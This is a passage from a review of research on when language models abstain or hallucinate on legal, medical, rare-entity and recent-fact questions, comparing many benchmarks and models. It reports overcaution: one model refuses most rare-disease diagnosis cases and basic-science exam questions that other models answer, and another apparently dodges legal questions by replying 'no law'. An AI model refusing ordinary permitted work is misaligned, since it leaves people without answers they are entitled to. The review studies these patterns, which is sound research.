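The three models score nearly the same on the study's own measure. But Gemini replied "no law" 75 times out of 300, GPT-4o 10 times and Claude once, and these replies never count as hallucinations. When Gemini did cite a law, it was much less reliable than the other two.

It is doubtful whether "no law" should count as abstention, because saying that no law applies is a claim about the law that can be false. The labels don't distinguish true "no law" replies from false ones. Since Claude cited a law in 299 of the same 300 cases, many of Gemini's "no law" replies were probably either mistakes or a way of avoiding the question. In eight cases Gemini's most frequent response was to refuse, but the team graded its second most frequent response instead, so these refusals don't appear in the results.

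Hallucination rates also varied by city, and the order of the models changed with them.

| City | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 43% | 45% | 48% | 45% |
| London | 58% | 57% | 49% | 55% |
| Sydney | 55% | 65% | 63% | 61% |

GPT-4o has the lowest rate in Los Angeles and Sydney but the highest in London. Each model gave 100 responses per city, so some of these gaps are tiny. In London, GPT-4o did worse than Claude by one response. Gemini has the lowest rate in London only if its "no law" replies are included. Without them, it has the highest rate in every city.

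The models did not reply "no law" more often for cities where they hallucinated more. Gemini gave that reply 25 times for Los Angeles, 26 for London and 24 for Sydney, although its major hallucinations rose from 34 for Los Angeles to 54 for Sydney.

Curran and colleagues suspect that models know less about the laws of smaller places because less text about them is online. The Sydney results fit this. When models cited the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, they hallucinated 39% of the time. When they cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales, they hallucinated all 32 times. But population can't be the whole explanation, because models did worse on London than on Los Angeles, even though England and Wales have more people than California.

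### Case law from 2024 to 2026

Earlier research on American courts also found that accuracy depends on jurisdiction. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) reports that the rates varied by court and period, and that the models often accepted false premises. It argues that for a legal claim to be reliable, the cited authority must be real and must support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. The answer to a trivia question with one permanent answer doesn't depend on place or date.

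Those models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

Demir's own experiment uses the 5,314 excerpts from US court opinions in the test portion of the CaseHOLD dataset. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citation stands for. In a second condition, Demir added the option that none of the holdings was right, and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so that "none" became the correct answer. The models got a one-sentence instruction and ran at their lowest reasoning setting.

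| Model | Accuracy, original task | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

In one item, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant only in hindsight. When the real holding was removed, all six models chose another case's holding about claims and remedies that a party had pursued too late.

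Most models that were less likely to pick a wrong holding were too likely to choose "none" when a listed holding was correct. Gemini was the exception. It was by far the best at choosing "none" when the correct holding was missing, and it still rarely rejected a correct one. Demir also tested models that give each option a probability instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30.1% of the altered items but rejected the correct one in 26.2% of the unaltered items.

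Of the six models, only GPT-4o mini can be compared with a SimpleQA result for the same version. It rarely abstained there too, answering 90.5% of the questions wrong. Claude Haiku 5.5's near-last place here is striking because its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, declined 82% of SimpleQA Verified questions. Either the newer version is less cautious in general, or the multiple-choice format makes it abstain less.

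Abstention is also low in *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained slightly more than the other models, but on only 3.66% of the questions. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined to answer 49.4% of the general questions in *KGHaluBench* (2026).

### Open questions in both fields

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in medicine and law without multiple choice. The models answered questions about legal cases and medical guidelines, then two follow-up questions from another language model, and had to cite sources throughout. The study used 100 opening questions per field and checked up to five claims per response, counting a claim as hallucinated if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it.

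Across the 15 model configurations without web search, the Spearman correlation between the legal and medical hallucination rates is 0.88. The rates range from 34% to 77% in law and from 73% to 96% in medicine. A true medical statement counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it, so the medical rates don't mean that most of the advice was false. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's medical rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 74.0% to 48.8%. Search hardly changed GPT-5.2-thinking's legal rate, which went from 33.5% to 35.6%.

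The original SimpleQA Verified run includes three of these models, though perhaps at other reasoning settings.

| Model | Wrong, share of all SimpleQA Verified questions | Wrong, share of attempted SimpleQA Verified questions | Hallucinated legal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 46% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23% | 57% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32% | 76% | 77.3% |

GPT-5 has the highest error rate on SimpleQA Verified as a share of all questions, yet it does best on HalluHard's legal questions. If errors are counted as a share of attempted questions instead, the models rank in the same order on both. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano avoid many errors on SimpleQA Verified by declining more than half of its questions, but HalluHard scores only the claims a model makes.

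For the same reason, a cautious model can do badly here. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest medical rate of all 15, at 95.7%.

### Medical facts, with permission to decline

In medicine, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with an "I do not know" option, reported in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*. They generated 24,542 multiple-choice questions from a database of published medical findings and gave them to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. The numeric questions ask for a range, such as how often a disease causes a symptom. The semantic questions, which can have more than one right answer, ask which of several items are most common.

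| Questions | Model | Attempted | Right, when attempted | Wrong, of all questions | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 numeric | Claude 3 Opus | 63.7% | 61.3% | 24.6% | 40% |
| 22,000 numeric | GPT-4 | 96.4% | 56.7% | 41.7% | 92% |
| 2,542 semantic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.3% | 68.7% | 28.6% | 77% |
| 2,542 semantic | GPT-4 | 98.3% | 68.4% | 31.1% | 95% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Based on the same counts, Claude's attempt rate on the semantic questions is 91.3%, but the article reports it as 94.6%.

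Claude abstained more than GPT-4 on both numeric and semantic questions, but its guessing rate was nearly twice as high on the semantic ones. Its overall guessing rate in medicine would therefore depend heavily on the mix of questions.

Claude tended to decline harder numeric questions. GPT-4 answered 7,348 of the questions that Claude declined and got 51% of them right, compared with 60% of the questions that both models answered. GPT-4's 51% isn't much better than always choosing the most common range, which scored 47% on a sample of 100 questions. Across groups of diseases, neither model's attempt rate correlated significantly with its accuracy.

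The original SimpleQA Verified run includes neither of these versions, so it can't show whether Claude 3 Opus was also the more cautious of the two on general questions.

Medical answers can also go out of date. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. The team used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the answers, and it judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them. Those 65 don't affect the ranking, since every model missed them. But Opus 5.5 raised the same objections to 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Those 60 do affect the ranking, and a model that follows newer medical guidance could lose points on them.

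### When the patient's details are missing

Declining to answer because a fact is unfamiliar is different from declining because the case lacks information. A doctor who has forgotten the usual dose of a drug can look it up, but however good their memory is, they have to ask whether the patient is pregnant if they don't know.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often fail to abstain on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, which includes questions on medical reasoning. Guessing at details missing from a question would be a serious failing in a medical assistant, but the finding doesn't show that the same models would invent a drug dose they had never learned. Claude 3 Opus did abstain on medical facts, declining more than a third of Avnat and colleagues' numeric questions.

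The format may discourage abstention too. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three medical multiple-choice sets, removing the correct answer and adding an option to abstain. On difficult real cases from the medical journal JAMA, with three wrong answers left, GPT-4o chose "None of the Above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. When the option was "I don't know" instead, GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, the rate expected from random choice among four options. When it was "I need assistance", GPT-5.2 chose it 20% of the time.

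All three options would have kept the model from endorsing a wrong diagnosis. But "None of the Above" resembles an ordinary exam answer, while the other two require the model to admit uncertainty. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) removed the "I don't know" option from another multiple-choice set for a related reason. With that option included, every question has a correct answer and is therefore formally answerable.

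Adding sample answers to the prompt can reverse which of two models abstains more. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Qwen3-14B abstained on 22.2% of the medical questions and Qwen3-4B on 8.6% when the prompt had no sample answers. With sample answers, the rates fell to 1.3% and 6.5%.

GPT-4o did better on a legal test of missing information. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), it correctly identified the evidence as insufficient in 72.1% of questions about statutes, compared with 54.4% for Qwen3-32B. But it also abstained on 13.4% of the questions when it had all the relevant text, so part of its success came from a general tendency to abstain. This again differs from SimpleQA, where it answered almost everything.

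The difference between hard and missing information also appears in *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 attempted similar shares of the entries that were hard to read but recoverable (78%, 81% and 80%). On entries the doctor had left blank, GPT-5.6 correctly left them blank 93% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude 79%. Claude also made up the most entries overall. The original SimpleQA Verified run predates all three models, so it has no general ranking of them to compare with these results.

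### Refusals that don't reflect ignorance

Developers try to keep their models from giving dangerous medical or biological information. When a model refuses for this reason, the refusal can look like an admission of ignorance in a table of results. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 on eight medical test sets. The prompts asked for a direct answer and didn't offer a way to decline.

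On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 17.4%, got 79.7% right and got 2.8% wrong. GPT-5 refused none, got 96.0% right and got 4.0% wrong. Fable 5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models but also the lowest error rate. It was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, compared with 96.0% for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error.

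Fable 5's refusals seem to have been triggered by the subject of the questions, not a lack of knowledge. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Over 90% of its refusals were on questions from the exam's basic-science part, which made up only 45% of the questions it answered.

The pattern was extreme on RareBench, where models suggest diagnoses for rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while the other three models refused none. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 cases when the prompt was reworded to remove the medical role. Its refusals contained no text, which suggests that a separate safety filter, rather than the model's safety training, blocked the requests before the model wrote anything.

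Of these four models, only GPT-5 was in the original SimpleQA Verified run, where it abstained on 5.4% of the questions. On MedQA and the other two text exams in the study, its refusal rate was 0.0%.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. In *Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?*, GPT-4o never answered for about 28% of the brain-scan images, while Grok and Gemini answered for every image on the first request. GPT-4o's reasons for refusing ranged from ethics to inability and changed between requests for the same image. It often refused at first but answered on a later attempt.

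In the study of medical risk words from the opening table, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker sent each of four chatbots 800 questions about what words such as "rare" mean for a patient's risk. They counted any reply without a number as an abstention. Anxious wording multiplied the odds of abstention by 4.6, and a more serious condition by 3.3. But when the system message required a number, the models gave one. GPT-4o's 93.5% therefore reflects its default way of answering patients at least as much as its knowledge.

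### Mistaking a disclaimer for an abstention

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and the model replies, "I can't give medical advice, but the usual maximum is 4 grams." A grader that compares the reply with a reference answer of 4 grams should mark it correct, but a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't" would count it as a refusal. If the model had said 8 grams, the program would record a dangerous error as a refusal.

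Counting answers with disclaimers as refusals can make a model look more cautious than it is. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 medical questions correctly, answer 30 incorrectly and decline 10. A fifth of its answers, 12 right and 6 wrong, start with a disclaimer. If the program counts all 18 as refusals, the attempt rate falls from 90% to 72%, the error rate from 30% to 24% and the guessing rate from 75% to 46%. Accuracy when attempted stays at 67%, so the mistake doesn't show up in that score. Another model with the same answers but no disclaimers would rank as far less cautious, although patients would get the same information from both.

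Some medical benchmarks use keywords to identify refusals. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) searches incorrect responses for statements such as that the answer cannot be determined. Okonkwo and colleagues combine keywords with the stop reason, a code that the developer's system returns with each response. Keywords can't explain their RareBench result, because each of Fable 5's refusals there had the refusal code and contained no text to search.

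## How far does the rarity of a fact explain the differences?

Factual benchmarks differ in both the subject and the obscurity of their questions. All models get fewer rare facts right, but some decline to answer more often, while others make more mistakes. A test with more obscure questions can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, even if each would respond to any given question the same way on either test. This probably explains some but not all of the disagreement between benchmarks.

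### Measuring popularity

Ideally, researchers would measure a fact's rarity by counting how often it appears in a model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views instead. Its benchmark, PopQA, contains about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata using templates for 16 relationships, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. A question's popularity is the monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page.

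For almost every relationship, models did worse on less popular subjects. GPT-3 got 35% of all the questions right and the smaller GPT-Neo 20B got 25%, but on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects they got 19% and 16%. The gap shrank from 10 points to 3 because a larger model mainly helped with well-known subjects. Some of the correct answers on obscure subjects were probably guesses, since a model can often infer someone's nationality from their name, and "red" is a decent guess for any question about a colour.

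PopQA scores every response as right or wrong, so it can't show how rarity affects abstention. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tells models to reply "unsure" when they aren't confident. It asks 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects. It measures each entity's popularity by views or votes where possible, and otherwise by the number of facts or works on record. It sorts the entities into three bands, each with a third of the total popularity, and draws the same number of questions from each band. For films, the top band, or head, contains 767 titles, while the bottom band, or tail, contains more than 7.5 million.

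The table gives the results for GPT-4 and for Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The last two columns can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Band | Right | Wrong | Attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 63.6% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | Middle | 33.4% | 19.7% | 53.1% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 34.9% | 20% |
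| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 46.5% | 36% |
| Llama 2 70B | Middle | 13.2% | 33.0% | 46.2% | 38% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 44.7% | 41% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both answered fewer questions correctly when the entities were rarer, but only GPT-4 abstained much more often. It attempted more questions than Llama 2 about common entities and fewer about rare ones. Their ranking by guessing rate also reversed, so leaving out the questions a model gets right doesn't remove the effect of rarity.

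### Facts seen once in training

A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so if it has never read the date, it can only guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) proved a lower limit on how often models get such arbitrary facts wrong.

The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a large training set concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthday doesn't appear in the training set. A model that gives dates as often as its training text does will give dates for those people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. The proof uses the once-seen facts to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The model may well get the once-seen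 facts right.

The exact result involves N training examples, a share s of them whose question appears only once, and at least w possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the answers it rates as likely and those answers' share of the training text. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third is 1.5 points for 100 million training examples and 11.8 points for one million. A once-seen share of 20% therefore gives a minimum error rate, before subtracting δ, of about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million.

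The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- Each question has a single correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training text contains no false statements. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make even more errors, because real training text does.
- The test questions come up as often as they do in the training text. A benchmark of deliberately obscure questions breaks this assumption.

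The limit is useful only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but not necessarily after the later training that turns it into a chatbot. A chatbot that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the result that didn't cover questions or abstentions. It found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 bound on the hallucination rate becomes uninformative for a large enough training set unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

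Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the rarity of facts relates to hallucination in very simple language models, which choose each item based on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. But in further experiments, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% at the same share of facts seen once. It did so by making the models less well calibrated. Models trained on equally rare facts can therefore hallucinate at quite different rates.

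The theory helps explain why models make mistakes about rare facts, but not why GPT-4 declined many more of the rare questions in Head-to-Tail than Llama 2 did. This is because the theory's minimum error rate depends on the training text, and models can differ in how they depart from calibration.

### Half-familiar names

One possible explanation is that some models answer or decline depending on whether a name is familiar. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of features, or patterns of internal activity, that lead the model to reply that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them.

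Claude answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can fail without the researchers intervening. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, but when asked for a paper by the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined this question too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this kind of error a misfire, which can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

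This is probably only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. Their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar signals (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) and used them to make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent details about unknown ones.

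If this account is right, a rare fact is easiest to identify as unknown when the name is unfamiliar too. The risk of hallucination would be greatest when a name is familiar enough to trigger an answer but the model has learned too little about it to answer correctly. Obscure facts about famous subjects would pose the same problem.

Such a model should therefore also be more likely to guess about a popular subject when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-4 fits this prediction, with a guessing rate of 39% in the head and 20% in the tail, but Llama 2 doesn't. Permission to abstain doesn't always stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates.

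The effect of popularity also varies among newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares three of them on 600 entities, 200 in each of three popularity bands. It measures an entity's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. The table gives the results for the least and most popular bands. Precision is the share of a model's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the model produces.

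| Model | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular | Recall, least popular | Recall, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 62% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 48% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 9% | 9% |

As entities become more popular, GPT-5.4 produces more of the facts about them, but a larger share of its statements is wrong. This would be expected if the model answered more readily when it recognised a name. DeepSeek V3.2 improves on both measures, and Llama 4 Scout hardly changes. Neither measure is an abstention rate, so GPT-5.4's match with the Claude finding is only indirect.

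### When the mix of questions changes

The mix of common and rare facts can reverse a ranking, just as the mix of subjects can. If model A attempts 95% of questions about common facts and 20% of questions about rare ones, while model B attempts 75% of both, A attempts more questions overall only when common facts make up more than about 73% of the benchmark.

| Model | Common facts | Rare facts | Test with 80% common facts | Test with 20% common facts |
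|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the first test, A attempts 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80% of the questions, so B looks more cautious. On the second, A attempts 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35% and looks far more cautious than B, even though neither model has changed its behaviour.

Reporting the results by popularity band removes the contradiction, because on both tests A scores 95% on common facts and 20% on rare ones, while B scores 75% on each. Researchers who want a single figure can take a weighted average of the bands, using the same mix of common and rare facts for both tests. With equal weights, A scores 57.5% and B scores 75% on either test.

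Reweighting makes the tests agree, but someone still has to choose the mix of common and rare facts. A attempts more questions than B when common facts make up more than about 73% of the test, and fewer below that. The rates for each band are therefore more useful than the reweighted figure, because readers can apply them to the mix of questions they expect to ask. Reweighting is also unreliable when a test has few questions in one band, because a handful of responses can then change the result.

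GPT-4 and Llama 2 are a real example of this reversal. On a test made up only of head and tail questions, GPT-4 would attempt more questions than Llama 2 if at least 37% were head questions, and fewer otherwise.

But such reversals were rare in Head-to-Tail. Across 14 of the models, including these two, the Spearman correlation between attempt rates in the head and in the tail is 0.97. GPT-4 moved three places, and no other model moved more than two. The correlation for accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.90. Much of this stability comes from the choice of models. The four original LLaMA models answered at least 90% of the questions in both bands, while the two Flan-T5 models declined most of them, so no plausible change in the mix of head and tail questions would have swapped those groups.

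Rarity didn't always make models more cautious. Vicuna 13B, a chatbot based on LLaMA, attempted 69% of head questions and 75% of tail questions.

### Page views and training text

All of this depends on whether popularity is a good measure of how often a subject appears in a model's training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked this directly for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of text, and compared these counts with Wikipedia page views.

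| Entities | Average Spearman correlation between page views and training counts |
|---|---|
| All | 0.76 |
| Most frequent in training | 0.41 |
| Least frequent in training | 0.10 |

The overall figure looks reassuring largely because of how the team chose the entities. From a larger sample of each type, they kept only the 200 that appeared most often in the training text and the 200 that appeared least often. A measure that put every entity in the correct group but ordered each group at random would still score 0.75.

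Page views can therefore separate common names from rare ones fairly well but are nearly useless for ranking the rare ones. For people in the bottom group, the correlation between page views and training counts was 0.003. A narrow range of counts tends to lower correlations, which may explain part of the drop. Still, when the researchers asked the larger OLMo model which of two rare entities was more popular, the resulting ranking matched the training counts better, with a correlation of 0.31.

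Other checks give mixed results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models assign to each name. But *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and the number of times a name appears in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. ESPN and Dell Technologies each appear just once in that sample, even though many verified facts refer to them.

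This problem affects the benchmarks that people use. Haas and colleagues describe SimpleQA as mostly niche, or "tail", questions, for which page views are least informative. Two sets of questions could have the same average page views even if the models' training data covered the subjects of one set much more than those of the other.

Page views also measure the popularity of a subject, not of a fact about it. Karpathy, for example, is well known, but the titles of his papers are much less so. The WitQA dataset instead uses a count of how often the subject and the relationship occur together, according to *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (2024). That count should better identify the kind of case Claude got wrong, in which the name is familiar but the detail is not.

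### What rarity leaves unexplained

GPT-4's results in Head-to-Tail also varied a great deal by subject, even within the most popular band.

| Head questions about | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3% | 14.8% | 36% |
| General subjects | 47.6% | 30.2% | 58% |
| Books | 22.8% | 24.4% | 32% |
| Academic research | 15.8% | 9.9% | 12% |

When GPT-4 didn't know the answer, it guessed almost five times as often on general subjects as on academic research. It also got more of the tail questions on general subjects right (27.3%) than of the head questions on research. Popularity explains some of these differences, because each field has its own popularity bands, and even a leading researcher attracts less attention than a leading film. But GPT-4 also got fewer than a quarter of the questions on the most popular books and authors right, and low popularity is unlikely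 to explain that.

Selecting questions that leading models fail also matters. A question can be hard because the fact is rare, but also because sources disagree or a more famous answer seems to fit. When a Head-to-Tail question asked who wrote *Choke*, a 1996 book by Stuart Woods, GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a novel with the same title. Matching two benchmarks by page views would not remove differences in these other sources of difficulty.

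Eight models have results on both SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric, which allows a rough test of whether rarity explains the differences. If the benchmarks differed only in how common their facts were, models should generally have answered more questions correctly and abstained less on the one with more common facts. Yet five of the eight both answered more questions correctly and abstained more on FACTS. This could happen if FACTS had more very common facts and more very rare ones. But that mix would less easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4 abstained much less on FACTS than on SimpleQA Verified, while GPT-5 mini abstained more.

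## How do recent facts and knowledge cutoffs affect abstention?

A fact that is well known today can be missing from a model's training data because it is too new. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date up to which its training data covers events. Two models that treat known and unknown facts the same way can therefore score differently on the same questions if their cutoffs differ. Which model looks more cautious depends on what the recent questions are about.

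Stated cutoffs are approximate, and the real cutoff can be up to a few months later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that responded that it had no information about anything from November 2023 onwards. But when prompted with a November 2023 cutoff, it produced information about that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which became public only on 8 November.

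### Changed facts, new events and dated facts

Suppose a company gets a new head after a model's cutoff. The model has learned the old name, probably from many documents, and still produces it just as readily, so familiarity gives no sign that the answer is out of date. To abstain, the model would have to account for the fact that companies change their heads and that time has passed since its cutoff.

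When an event first happens after the cutoff, the model has no old answer to repeat. *SEAT* (2025) includes sample replies from a model asked about events it had never seen. When asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on 16 January 2025 (prime minister of Bulgaria), it replied that it couldn't find any information. The unfamiliar name may have helped it abstain, but it also declined to say whom Steve Witkoff met in Moscow on 11 April 2025, although it recognized Witkoff as a property developer. The date in the question may have been a cue.

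A question can include a date without being about recent facts. The answer to "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967?" will never change, and any current model's training data covers those years. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the correct response is that the question has no answer. GPT-4o got the timeline wrong, and its knowledge cutoff didn't cause the error.

### FreshQA

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, built a benchmark for current knowledge called FreshQA. Its 600 questions were originally divided equally among four types:

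- never-changing, such as which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping
- slow-changing, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers
- fast-changing, such as which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award
- false-premise, such as the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he didn't play.

In FreshQA's April 2023 tests without search, GPT-4 refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions and ChatGPT 16%, so a model can learn to abstain more on this type of question even though familiarity doesn't help. FreshQA gives no credit for these refusals because it requires a definitive answer, but an outdated answer is sometimes right by luck. For example, *Succession* was the most recent Emmy winner for best drama at the time of the paper, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the right answer.

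A premise that is false today can have been true at a model's knowledge cutoff. FreshQA includes a question about how much longer Brittney Griner will spend in a Russian prison. The premise is false because Russia released her in December 2022, but a model with training data up to that autumn would have learned that she was in prison.

Vu and colleagues update the reference answers regularly and recommend testing on the latest version. This keeps the answers correct, but a model's score can fall between versions even if the model hasn't changed.

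### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues turned FreshQA into an abstention test by comparing its versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024, which came before and after the latest knowledge cutoff of any model they tested. If the answer to a question had changed between the two versions, the correct response was to abstain.

On these questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less often when they should have. But accuracy and abstention rose together on another part of AbstentionBench, which consists of mathematics problems with missing information.

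One likely reason for the FreshQA result is that a model can't tell which answers changed in those seven weeks, since the questions look the same either way. A model that answers them all confidently does well on the unchanged questions and badly on the changed ones, while a model that hedges on them all may do the reverse. So the trade-off doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge itself makes models less willing to abstain.

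The design also gives models with later cutoffs an advantage in accuracy. An answer that changed in early 2024 is the same in both versions, so the benchmark treats the question as answerable for every model. A model whose training data ends in 2023 would be marked wrong for giving the old answer and overcautious for abstaining.

Few answers probably changed. If each of the 150 fast-changing answers changes about once a year, only about 20 would change in 51 days. Also, 13 of the 20 models in the study derive from Meta's Llama, so their results may not be independent. The finding is a good reason not to infer abstention from accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how strongly the two conflict.

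### New items in Minecraft

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) is a larger test of events after the cutoff. It has 300 questions based on pages added after 31 March 2025 to a wiki about the video game *Minecraft*, and 700 based on older pages. It excludes questions that contain a year or words such as "new", which would have revealed which items were newer.

Without access to the wiki, models gave "I don't know" responses to only 17.1% of the questions about new items. They denied that the item or feature existed in another 32.4% of responses, and gave an answer in most of the rest. Some of those answers were right, because a player can often work out how a new item behaves from older ones. GPT-OSS 120B, whose cutoff predates all the new pages, still scored 19.8%.

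A model that denies something exists risks being wrong when the question is about something new. Copper horse armor gives four armor points, but Qwen3 32B, given passages from the older wiki, replied that it wasn't a recognised item and would give none. If denials counted as abstentions, the average abstention rate without the wiki would rise from 17.1% to 49.5%.

Haas and colleagues also tested three of the models on SimpleQA Verified. Gemini 2.5 Flash has two rows because Thakur and colleagues tested it with reasoning ("thinking") on and off.

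| Model | Abstained, SimpleQA Verified | Abstained, older *Minecraft* items | Abstained, new *Minecraft* items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.6% | 24.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 57.8% | 28.3% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 3.1% (standard settings) | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | no figure | 30.1% | 45.0% |

With thinking on, the models' abstention ranking on new items is the same as on SimpleQA Verified. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash moves from last place to first. Thinking significantly reduced abstention on new items in 8 of 13 models and significantly increased it in none. A ranking by abstention on recent facts can therefore depend on whether thinking is on, which many results tables don't mention.

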